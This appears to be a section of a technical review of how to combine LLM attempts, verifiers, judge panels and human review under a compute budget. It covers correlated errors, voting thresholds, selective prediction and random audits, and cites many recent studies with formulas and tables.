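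| Attempts | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by A | 100% | 18% | 59% |
| 10 by each | 100% | 46% | 73% |
| 20 by B | 100% | 64% | 82% |

This advantage requires a verifier that can recognise the rare correct answers. A majority vote could not pick them out, because both models are nearly always wrong on the hard tasks.

A vote among models of unequal accuracy can do worse than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

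The weaker models, with scores as low as 57.7%, also lowered the vote's accuracy, but they can't be the main cause, because fifteen independent voters with the panel's average accuracy of 75% would reach the right majority about 98% of the time. The vote was still almost ten points better than the average model, which makes it a reasonable choice for a user who doesn't know which model is best. A user who has tested the models on similar questions would do better to use the best one.

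Chen found the same with smaller panels. Across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, voting scored on average 10 points lower than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points lower on easier ones. Results improved when the models were about equally accurate. With three votes each, a mixed group from six such models beat repeated samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average. Error correlation was 0.42 between those models and 0.80 between samples from the best one, so even unlimited samples from that model would amount to only 1.25 effective votes. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, the gain fell to 2.0 points and was no longer statistically significant.

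### Choosing models that differ

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models made independent errors, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate ones. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can add more to a panel than a more accurate one. Their method builds a panel one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers provide the most information about the right answer, given the models already chosen. On medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews, this worked better than choosing the most accurate models. The method requires a set of questions with known answers.

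Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a measure of diversity that requires no answer key. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the responses in pairs, as a program does when it makes a zip file. If two texts take up much less space together than separately, they share patterns. After correcting for length and for which characters the texts contain, the researchers used the remaining differences to choose varied panels of five. They then compared the 200 most varied panels with others of equal accuracy, on ten benchmarks unrelated to the prompts:

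| Majority vote, per 100 questions | Varied panels | Comparison panels |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Choosing for diversity removed about one wrong answer in ten. This gain is small but useful, because the measure takes little compute. Tieman and Markou suspect that current models don't differ enough to allow a larger gain.

Diversity between a generator and its checker matters for oversight because the damage occurs when both accept something false. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, and used a simple trained classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false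 claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula for joint errors explains why the gain was so small. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each checker's error rate to 15% reduces that share to 6.8%. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be better than a less accurate one from another.

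Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. The rate of such cases is a minimum for the true rate of shared errors. The method misses every case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is how a shared misconception would usually appear.

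### Different information and different kinds of check

Some shared failures come from missing information. Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. Polling more models can't supply a missing document. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from giving models authoritative sources, not from consensus. Their experiment doesn't test whether providing sources helps, because none of the models had internet access or other tools.

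Giving every attempt the same source would raise accuracy if the source is good, but an error in the source could make all the attempts fail together. To make errors less correlated, the attempts would need different sources or methods. For example, one could derive a formula while another estimates the same quantity by simulation. This approach is sensible, but there is much less evidence that it works than that switching models alone isn't enough.

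There is a stronger argument for verifiers of different kinds. Let f₁(x) and f₂(x) be the chances that two verifiers accept a particular wrong attempt x. If they decide separately, the share of wrong attempts that both accept is

mean of f₁ × mean of f₂ + covariance of f₁ and f₂

This is the Eckhardt–Lee formula for two different methods. Two similar verifiers are more likely to err on the same attempts, so the covariance is positive. If one verifier is strict where the other is lenient, the covariance is negative, and the pair does better than independent verifiers would.

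Suppose half of wrong programs contain a convincing error of logic, and the other half contain a visible slip in rarely used code. A model judge accepts 36% of the first kind and 4% of the second, while a test suite accepts 4% of the first and 36% of the second. Each accepts 20% of wrong programs overall. 1.4% pass both, compared with 4% if the two verifiers' errors were independent and 6.6% for two judges with the same weaknesses.

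Real model judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them fooled at least six of eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate, about 15% would have done so. Running a program or formally checking a proof depends much less than a model judge does on whether an argument sounds convincing.

Finding out whether two verifiers complement each other requires collecting attempts known to be wrong and counting how many pass both checks. If none of 300 typical wrong attempts passes both, the joint false-positive rate is probably below 1%, which may still be too high for tasks that the generator rarely solves.

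## Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

A fixed computing budget can go toward more attempts, a stronger generator, more checks of each attempt, or a stricter pass mark. A stricter pass mark uses more compute because the verifier rejects more attempts. The best choice depends on the size of the budget.

Suppose an attempt costs one unit and is right 30% of the time, and a check also costs one unit and accepts 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. A stricter pass mark accepts 60% and 2%. A majority of three independent checks accepts 97% and 3%. A stronger generator is right 50% of the time but costs four units per attempt. The chance of submitting a right answer is then:

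| Most units per task | One check | Stricter pass mark | Three checks | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| 20 | 78% | 82% | 79% | 84% |
| 40 | 79% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| 100 | 79% | 93% | 94% | 90% |

Each option is the best one at some budget. With 8 units the main risk is ending up with no accepted attempt, so cheap attempts with one check do best. With 100 units the precision ceiling is what matters, and better checking raises it. (The column for three checks is optimistic, because real checks tend to repeat each other's mistakes.)

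### Early rules

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) chose how to spend compute based on the difficulty of the question. They sorted MATH problems into five levels by how often a version of Google's PaLM 2 solved each one in 2,048 attempts, then found the best method for each level. Revising an answer worked better on easier problems, where the first answer was often nearly right. Independent attempts or a search over partial solutions worked better on harder problems, which may need a different approach. Choosing the method by level matched the performance of best-of-n with about a quarter of the compute, though no method helped much on the hardest problems. The comparison leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem, so the saving would be smaller in practice.

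Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied how to split compute between attempts and checks when the same model does both. If a check takes λ times as many tokens as an attempt, S attempts with V checks each cost

C = S · (1 + λV)

in units of one attempt. In their main experiment λ was 2, so an attempt with 32 checks cost 65 times as much as an unchecked one. Earlier comparisons had counted only the attempts, which made checking look efficient, since it matched majority voting with a quarter as many. Once Singhi and colleagues counted all the compute, checking needed 8 times as much as voting to reach the same accuracy on MATH, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. On a harder contest, AIME 2024, it nearly doubled voting's accuracy, for 256 times the compute.

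They also fitted the best numbers of attempts and checks to the budget:

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

With ten times the budget, a user should make about 3.7 times as many attempts and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each one. The advice to vote first and check later applies only to tasks with short answers that can match across attempts. Proofs and long programs need some form of checking from the start.

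### Planning from a small pilot

Iyengar proposes measuring the generator and verifier first. The method, called SPLIT, has three steps:

1. Make a few attempts (typically 8 to 64) at each of a set of tasks with known answers, and record which attempts are right and which ones the verifier accepts.
2. Estimate how much the tasks vary in difficulty, how far the available models fail on the same ones, and how often the verifier errs.
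3. Predict the success rate of every affordable combination of models, attempts and checks, and use the best.

The test used half of each benchmark's tasks for the pilot and the other half to measure the result. The table shows how many percentage points each rule scored, on average, below the combination that was best in hindsight. Not every rule applied in every setting.

| Rule | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
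|---|---|---|
| SPLIT, best version for each setting | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Exponents of Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 11.9 |
| One judge call per attempt | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Strongest model only | 0.9 | 12.7 |
| Nine judge calls per attempt | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Equal shares for all models | 2.3 | 16.7 |
| Most accurate model per unit of cost | 3.4 | 20.7 |

Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points somewhere, but the largest losses slightly overstate the rules' weakness. The strongest-model rule and the exponents rule (Iyengar's own adaptation) lost about 12 points on MATH because, at the smallest budgets, they required a 70-billion-parameter model that there was too little compute to run even once. They therefore submitted nothing, while SPLIT made three attempts with a small model and solved 36% of the problems. Anyone applying those rules by hand would notice that the model didn't fit the budget. SPLIT's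 figure of 0.8 also assumes that the user picks the right version. On SWE-bench Verified, one version lost 2.4 points, and letting the program choose between two versions lost 0.6.

SPLIT can plan well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the options. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11 points, but most of that error was common to all the combinations, and the plan it chose was only half a point below the best. But the pilot has to resemble the real work. When Iyengar used small pilots of the oldest coding agents on SWE-bench, every forecasting method badly underestimated the newer agents.

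Stopping at the first accepted attempt saves compute without any planning. On programming contests, it gave the same success rate as using the whole budget on every task, and used 5% to 25% less compute. Using the saved compute on the remaining unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

Filtering can lower the success rate when the budget is small. A coding agent fixed 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each. The rate fell to 25.1% when patches were submitted only if a model judge gave them at least a 50% chance of being right. The judge must have rejected about 23% of the correct patches, and there was no second attempt to replace them. Filtering a single attempt is worth doing only if a wrong patch does more harm than no patch. SPLIT used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. With two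 or more attempts, submitting the patch with the highest score worked better than filtering by any minimum score.

### Asking the judge again

A judge's verdict is partly random, so it seems sensible to ask several times and take the majority. Iyengar proves when this raises the precision ceiling. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of right and wrong attempts that one call accepts, and T_k and F_k the shares that a majority of k calls accepts. Then k calls lower the ceiling if

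F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

Repeated judging hurts if it increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. As in Condorcet's theorem, an attempt that passes 75% of single calls will pass almost every large majority vote, whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose 60% of wrong answers are persuasive and pass 75% of calls to the judge, while the other 40% pass only 5%. One call accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%. If the judge always accepts 90% of right answers and always rejects the other 10%, voting doesn't change how many right answers are accepted. With a solve rate of 40%, voting then lowers the ceiling, the share of accepted answers that are right, from 56% to 50%. If instead every right answer passes 60% of calls, the vote accepts all of them and raises the ceiling from 46% to 53%, even though it also accepts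 more wrong answers.

Both cases occur in practice. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine calls:

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Tasks where the ceiling fell | 61% | 14% or fewer |
| Change in success, 4 to 64 attempts | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

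On MATH-500, many wrong answers convinced most of the judges, so additional judge calls mostly confirmed the mistake. On GPQA's science questions, wrong answers were less convincing, and the majority of judges rejected them.

Even on GPQA, making nine judge calls per attempt was a bad way to use a fixed compute budget. If a judge call uses as much compute as an attempt, a checked attempt takes 2 units with one call and 10 with nine, so the same budget covers a fifth as many attempts. Always making nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best plan, and also below always making one.

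### Better verifiers from weak ones

A simple majority vote gives a poor judge the same weight as a good one. Weaver, the system from the earlier comparison of best-of-n with judges, weights judges by their estimated accuracy. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used it to combine 33 verifiers (reward models and judges), each with at most 72 billion parameters. Weaver turns each score into a yes-or-no vote, discards the worst verifiers, and estimates the accuracy of the rest almost entirely from how often they agree.

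If their errors are independent, two verifiers that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of attempts, while two that are each right 60% of the time agree on 52%. With three or more verifiers, you can work out which ones are accurate from how often each pair agrees. Weaver needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how many attempts are right overall.

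With 100 attempts per question by Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

| Selector | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Ten reward models, equal weights | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 81.0% | 91.9% |

This very large gain brought an ordinary model up to the level of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that scored 86.7%. But the method takes a lot of compute, because every attempt needs more than 30 verifier calls. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a small model, with 400 million parameters, to imitate the combined score, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy. They say this cuts checking compute by up to 99.97%, although the totals they give for one question, 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations), imply 97%.

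The results on science questions are less certain than the table suggests. Iyengar got 43% on GPQA by selecting the answer with Weaver's highest score, which is no better than a single attempt. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) got 66% for Weaver on GPQA using Weaver's published data, and 64% on GPQA Diamond. It is unclear why these results differ, which is another reason to run a pilot.

FUSE estimates the weights without any known answers. Estimating accuracy from agreement fails if verifiers share errors, because two verifiers with the same misconception agree often and so look accurate. FUSE reduces this problem by searching for cut-off scores that make the verifiers' votes look as independent as possible, and it estimates each verifier's accuracy separately for each question. On Weaver's data, FUSE did about as well as Weaver, scoring 64.4% on GPQA Diamond compared with Weaver's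 64.1%.

Combining verifiers helped much less on harder questions. Lee and colleagues took 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, and kept only those that Gemini 3 Pro had solved at least once in 50 attempts, so a perfect selector would have scored 100%. A random pick scored 52.1%, FUSE 54.3%, a plain average of seven verifiers 51.4%, and Weaver 51.2%. FUSE therefore recovered less than a twentieth of the possible gain, and the other two methods did worse than random. The large gains on the easier benchmarks probably depend on verifiers that are already fairly competent on the questions.

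### Finer scores

A single judge can also provide more information than the mark it writes down. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages all the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns equal probability to 4 and 5, the score is 4.5. If it assigns 30% to 4 and 70% to 5, the score is 4.7.

One example compares a right and a wrong attempt at speeding up a database query. Over 100 evaluations, an ordinary judge marking from 1 to 5 scored the right attempt higher 12 times and gave both the same mark 88 times. Breaking those ties by coin toss would give the right attempt 56 wins on average. With averaged probabilities, the right attempt won 69 times, and with a 20-point scale, 77 times.

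The gains over many pairs of attempts were smaller. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 73.1% to 77.5% with a finer scale, and from 74.7% to 77.5% when Kwok and colleagues averaged 16 evaluations instead of using one. Using three criteria together (meeting the specification, correct output, no sign of errors) ranked 78.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one alone. A single evaluation with averaged probabilities matched 16 evaluations by the ordinary judge, so averaging probabilities improves the ranking with little extra compute wherever the model's probabilities are available.

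The method raised success on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5% by picking among five attempts by GPT-5.5, with coverage at 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, it chose among one attempt from each of three models and reached 78.2%. The three models averaged 76.1%, but the best scored 76.8% alone, so someone who already knew which model was best would gain 1.4 points from the method.

The number of comparisons needed to judge every pair of attempts grows quickly with the number of attempts. Kwok and colleagues reduce it by first comparing each attempt with two others, then comparing every attempt with only a chosen number of leaders. For 20 attempts and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190. But each comparison in their main experiments took 24 judge calls, eight for each of three criteria, so checking the attempts can still use more compute than generating them.

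*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* instead uses a fast verifier, a single small layer that reads the generator's internal representations of all the attempts together and so can use the similarities between them. Judging 16 attempts took 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds when a language model chose between them. This speed lets the verifier judge unfinished attempts as they develop and stop all of them once one contains a convincing answer, which gave the same accuracy as other verifiers in less than half the time. The generator had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to long agent tasks.

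### How many judges should approve

A panel does not have to decide by majority. If accepting a wrong attempt is worse than rejecting a right one, it should demand more approvals. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measure the loss as

loss = share of right attempts rejected + κ · (share of wrong attempts accepted)

where κ is the number of wrong attempts per right one, multiplied by how much worse it is to accept a wrong attempt than to reject a right one. If one attempt in five is right and both errors do equal harm, κ is 4.

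Take five independent judges that each accept 80% of right attempts and 25% of wrong ones:

| Approvals required | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Loss, κ = 1 | Loss, κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 37% | 0.37 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 94% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 74% | 1.6% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A majority rule is best when κ = 1, and requiring four approvals is best when κ = 4. In repeated sampling, rejecting a correct attempt often means only that another must be generated, so κ is usually high and strict rules make sense.

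Shared errors weaken the strict rules. If the five judges always agreed, requiring all five approvals would let through 25% of wrong attempts instead of 0.1%. Li and Hai therefore measured how real judges err, using 174,384 votes by 28 models on four kinds of question, such as whether a piece of evidence supports a claim and whether a program is correct. They chose the number of approvals using half the items and measured the loss on the other half, averaging over values of κ from 0.25 to 4:

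| How the number of approvals was chosen | Loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| By cost, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| By cost, allowing for shared errors | 50.77 |

Most of the improvement came from taking the costs into account, which anyone with an estimate of the judges' error rates can do. Modelling the shared errors also helped, but less. Researchers had planted faults in many of the wrong items, and models may find these faults easier or harder to spot than their own mistakes.

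Asking the same model three times lowered the loss by only 0.001 on average. Kwok and colleagues did see a gain from 16 evaluations, but their judge was assessing long records of agents at work, where a single evaluation is probably noisier than a yes-or-no answer to a short question. For short questions, at least, extra judge calls should go to different models.

### Several attempts or one longer attempt

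The budget can also go into one attempt, by having the model reason for longer or revise its answer. Revision has a simple break-even point. If a first answer is right with probability p, and revision corrects a share r of wrong answers but spoils a share d of right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − p) · r − p · d

Revision raises accuracy only if p, the share of first answers that are right, is below r / (r + d), where r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and d is the share of right answers it spoils. For example, if a model corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, revision raises its accuracy only on tasks where fewer than 80% of its first answers are right.

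Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, compared the options in dollars, charging for every call, including the checks. Their results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, and Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger one, were:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Tasks in apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, one attempt | 77% ($0.051) | 99% ($0.013) | 49% ($0.020) |
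| Flash, one attempt with revision | 80% ($0.096) | 98% ($0.017) | 34% ($0.030) |
| Flash, several attempts and a judge | 87% ($0.176) | 96% ($0.077) | 51% ($0.026) |
| Opus 5.5, one attempt | 95% ($0.103) | 93% ($0.028) | 93% ($0.097) |

An agent in an app can't undo its actions, so for those tasks the model wrote several plans and carried out only the chosen one. On mathematics, several attempts worked better than revision, but a single attempt by Opus 5.5 did better than either and cost about as much as revision. On programming, Flash did well without extra compute, and adding it made the results slightly worse. There were only 60 mathematics problems, so each is worth 1.7 points and the smaller differences are weak evidence.

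The selection method mattered more than the number of attempts. Across five cheap models and 100 programming tasks, a judge choosing among three programs submitted a correct one in 376 of 500 cases, while a single attempt was correct in 419. In 61 cases, the judge made no usable choice even though the first available program was correct. Submitting that program whenever the judge made no usable choice would have raised the total to 437 at no extra cost. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests gave 453 correct submissions and cost 12% to 49% less than using a judge. On mathematics, paying for a judge with the same fallback added almost nothing, giving correct answers in 186 of 292 cases compared with 182 for a majority vote.

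Longer attempts often stop improving because the model gets stuck. One simple way to lengthen a model's reasoning is to replace the marker that ends it with the word "Wait". According to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), earlier researchers found that longer reasoning was mostly the model revising itself and was no more accurate. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods that build each answer on earlier ones, using three models and three sets of problems. In 53.8% of runs, the model had settled by the fourth round into a set of answers that it rarely left.

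Their remedy is to switch between models, since one model may escape a set of answers where another gets stuck. Runs with switching found correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than independent attempts using the same amount of compute. This is evidence that revision can find answers that repeated sampling misses, though the gain is only in coverage.

Time can matter as much as compute. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that one long chain of reasoning needed fewer tokens than a majority vote to reach a given accuracy on MATH-500. But the samples for a vote can be generated at the same time, so the vote was up to 1.6 times faster.

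### When the check is an experiment

In machine-learning research, the only convincing check of an idea may be to train a model with it, which can take far more compute than thinking of the idea. The rules above don't cover this case, because Singhi and colleagues counted a check as using as much compute as one or two attempts, and Iyengar counted it as one attempt or less.

The cost formula still applies, with a large λ. Suppose an idea costs 1 unit and an experiment costs 100. Five per cent of ideas are good, and the experiment confirms 90% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. A judge costs 1 unit per call and accepts 80% of good ideas and 25% of bad ones, like the five judges above. Screening ideas before running experiments gives:

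| Screening | Compute per good idea confirmed | Confirmed ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,240 | 49% |
| One judge | 830 | 75% |
| Four of five independent judges | 340 | 98% |

When each check uses this much of the budget, even a mediocre judge saves more than it uses, because each experiment it prevents would have taken 100 units. Asking five judges uses little by comparison. If the five always agreed, however, the panel would screen no better than one judge, and each confirmed idea would take about 940 units. A strict panel also rejects a quarter of the good ideas in this example, and no experiment will test them. If the judges share a misconception, the good ideas they reject may be the most original ones.

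## How much human review selection can save

Suppose the system keeps generating attempts, and a person reviews each one the verifier accepts, until one is correct. A larger sampling budget then produces more correct results, but it doesn't reduce the number of reviews per correct result.

### The cost of a right result

As before, a is the chance that an attempt is right and the verifier accepts it, and s is the chance that the verifier accepts it, right or wrong. A right, accepted result takes 1/a attempts on average. The verifier accepts a share s of those attempts, so the person reviews s/a of them:

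cost per right result = (attempt cost + verifier cost) / a + review cost × s/a

With solve rate p, true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f, the number of reviews is

s/a = 1 + (1 − p)·f / (p·t)

The 1 is the review of the right result itself, and the other term counts the wrong results that the person reads along the way. For tasks with solve rates of 30% and 5%, the formulas give:

| Verifier | Attempts, 30% | Reviews, 30% | Attempts, 5% | Reviews, 5% |
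|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 3.3 | 20 | 20 |
| Accepts 90% of right, 10% of wrong | 3.7 | 1.26 | 22 | 3.1 |
| Accepts 60% of right, 2% of wrong | 5.6 | 1.08 | 33 | 1.6 |
| Accepts 90% of right, 1% of wrong | 3.7 | 1.03 | 22 | 1.2 |

On the harder task, even a mediocre verifier cuts the number of reviews from 20 to about three. Lowering its false-positive rate from 10% to 1% removes most of the remaining reviews, with the same 22 attempts. If better tests aren't available, a stricter pass mark also reduces reviews. The verifier that accepts only 60% of correct attempts needs 50% more attempts on the harder task but halves the reviews. It is the cheaper choice there unless an attempt and its check together cost more than 13% of what a review costs.

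*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* uses the same formula for the number of reviews and tries to lower it for written proofs. The researchers split the judge's work in two. One model looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in its parts, and another checks each proposed error 16 times to decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Checking a specific objection turned out to be easier than judging a whole proof. With a limit of 5% on the share of valid proofs rejected, the method improved on a vote of 16 ordinary judgments. If one proof in 20 is valid, the measured rates imply:

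| Method | Contest problems: wrong proofs rejected | Reviews per valid proof | Research problems: wrong proofs rejected | Reviews per valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 16 judgments | 38.4% | 13.3 | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| Separate search and check | 70.4% | 6.9 | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| Same, with a trained checker | 89.6% | 3.1 | 62.3% | 8.5 |

The researchers set the pass marks on the same proofs they used to measure the results, so a new set of proofs would probably need somewhat more reviews. They also deliberately used fairly weak judge models. Still, on research problems a mathematician would have to read more than eight proofs to find a valid one.

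### Why larger budgets can need more review

The number of reviews per right result rises with the budget, because later attempts go to the harder tasks. If every task were equally hard, the number would be the same at any budget.

Suppose a person reviews the first program that passes on each task. In the two-difficulty model of Stroebl and colleagues, the person reviews 1.2 programs for each correct one among those that pass on the first attempt. That figure is 1.7 for the second attempt, 2.4 for the third, and about 2.7 for late attempts. The average over all tasks rises only from 1.2 to 1.4, because most tasks are finished early. A team that looked only at the average would miss how many more reviews the later attempts need for each correct program.

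Very hard tasks take many more attempts and reviews per right result. At a solve rate of 0.5%, with the verifier in the running example, each right result takes 222 attempts and 23 reviews. There may be enough compute for the attempts, but few experts would read 22 plausible wrong proofs to get one right one. When reviewing time is scarce, it may be better to stop sampling a task before the compute runs out, or to require stronger evidence for attempts that pass late.

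### When review can be dropped

As long as a person reads every accepted result, the number of reviews per right result can't fall below one. Going lower means leaving some results unreviewed. If a review would catch any error, this makes sense when

share of accepted results that are wrong × damage per error < cost of a review

In the running example, 21% of accepted results are wrong. If a review takes half an hour, dropping it saves time only if an error takes less than about 2.4 hours to fix. That may be true of a script for a one-off plot, but probably not of a lemma that other proofs will rely on. If an error takes 100 hours to fix, precision would have to exceed 99.5%, which at a 30% solve rate requires a false-positive rate below about 0.2%.

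The rule treats a review as all or nothing, but reviewers can also read faster or slower. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a review as a search in which the chance of still having missed an existing error falls exponentially with time. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and letting it through costs c minutes, checking pays only when the error rate q is above

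q† = κ / (c − R)

Above that rate, the best checking time is κ · ln(q/q†). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold q† is 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 16 minutes on each result if 20% of results are wrong, and about 4 minutes if 2% are.

The share of results that leave review with an error is 0.85% in both cases. With a better generator, a reviewer who follows the rule saves time but lets through the same share of errors. Quality improves only when checking gets easier, the stakes rise, or the error rate falls below the threshold. This result depends on the assumed form of the search, and Lijo found that the share does not stay constant under other assumptions.

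Trusting a system too much does more harm than trusting it too little. In the same example, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of the true one saves about 12 minutes per result but loses 33.5 minutes overall after counting the extra errors. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each of several business briefs. When its prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. Nobody has yet run this experiment on people.

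### Reviewing only the doubtful results

A compromise, known as *selective prediction*, is to accept some results automatically and send the rest to a person. An obvious way to choose is by whether the attempts agree, so the system accepts unanimous answers and a person reviews split votes.

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports results for a similar filter, which used a separate verification step instead of disagreement. Without the filter, 71.5% of the system's predictions from clinical notes were right. The filter sent 27.7% of the predictions to review, and 84.4% of the rest were right. The cases sent to review included about 861 of the roughly 1,425 errors, so a person reading just over a quarter of the output would see 60% of the errors. The other 564 would go unreviewed, and reviewers would still have to correct the errors they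 saw. If they corrected 70% of those, as the paper assumes for illustration, about 820 errors would remain in total.

*READY or Not* (2026) points out that the share of cases a business agent refers to people does not measure what happens to those cases. The evaluation should cover the system and its reviewers together. People may also handle a case differently when a system refers it to them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025), clinicians looked for pneumonia, heart failure and a lung disease with help from a model, and the system could withhold predictions on cases where the model was usually wrong. Withholding them reduced the overall harm from misplaced trust but increased the number of false negatives.

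Disagreement cannot reveal shared errors, such as the 9% of unanimous verdicts that Kohli's nine judges got wrong. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 50 years. It contained a mistake that a human review and 12 rounds of AI review missed but the separate search for errors found. Results on which every attempt agrees therefore need some checking too, and the checks should not depend on any model's doubts.

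### Random audits

A person can do this check with an audit, reviewing a random sample of the accepted results and using the share of errors to estimate precision. In the running example, an audit of 300 results would find about 62 errors, giving an estimated precision of 79%, give or take 5 percentage points.

If the audit finds no errors, the error rate could still be above zero. With a true error rate e, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of approximately

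e ≤ 3/n

So 300 clean results show that the error rate is probably below 1%. In Lijo's example, review can stop once an audit shows that the rate is below 0.85%, which takes 352 clean results. At half an hour per result, these audits take 150 and 176 hours, far less than the 5,000 hours needed to review 10,000 results.

A small audit is weak evidence that an error rate is low. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports that a second check agreed with all 40 verdicts it covered. The paper notes that this only bounds the disagreement rate at about 7%, well above the error rate in question, which was around 0.5%. The second check also came from a model, so it could not rule out errors that both models share.

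A system must be much better than the target to pass an audit. One with an error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing 300 results without an error. If one or two errors turn up, the team can extend the sample and calculate a new bound, but it should set the rules for doing so in advance. Otherwise it could keep extending the audit until the bound meets the target.

An audit is also valid only for the generator, verifier and kind of task it covered. In the running example, precision is 79% on tasks with a 30% solve rate but 32% on tasks with a 5% solve rate. A new generator can change precision in either direction, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but, as Iyengar found, gets a larger share of them past the same tests. Each such change requires a new audit, so a team that switches models every few months has to budget for regular audits.

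### Reviewers make mistakes too

All these calculations treat the human verdict as correct, but human reviewers make mistakes too. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, describes a trial in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine errors.

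Reviewers who find three of the nine errors in a paper have found enough to reject it. But if they have the same 30% chance of noticing an error when it is the only one, review helps much less than the cost model assumes. In the running example, it would raise precision from 79% to only 85%, and skipping it would save time overall whenever an error wastes less than about 8 hours, instead of 2.4. The audit bound would also be weaker, because if an auditor with that 30% chance finds no errors in 300 results, the true error rate could still be 3.3%.

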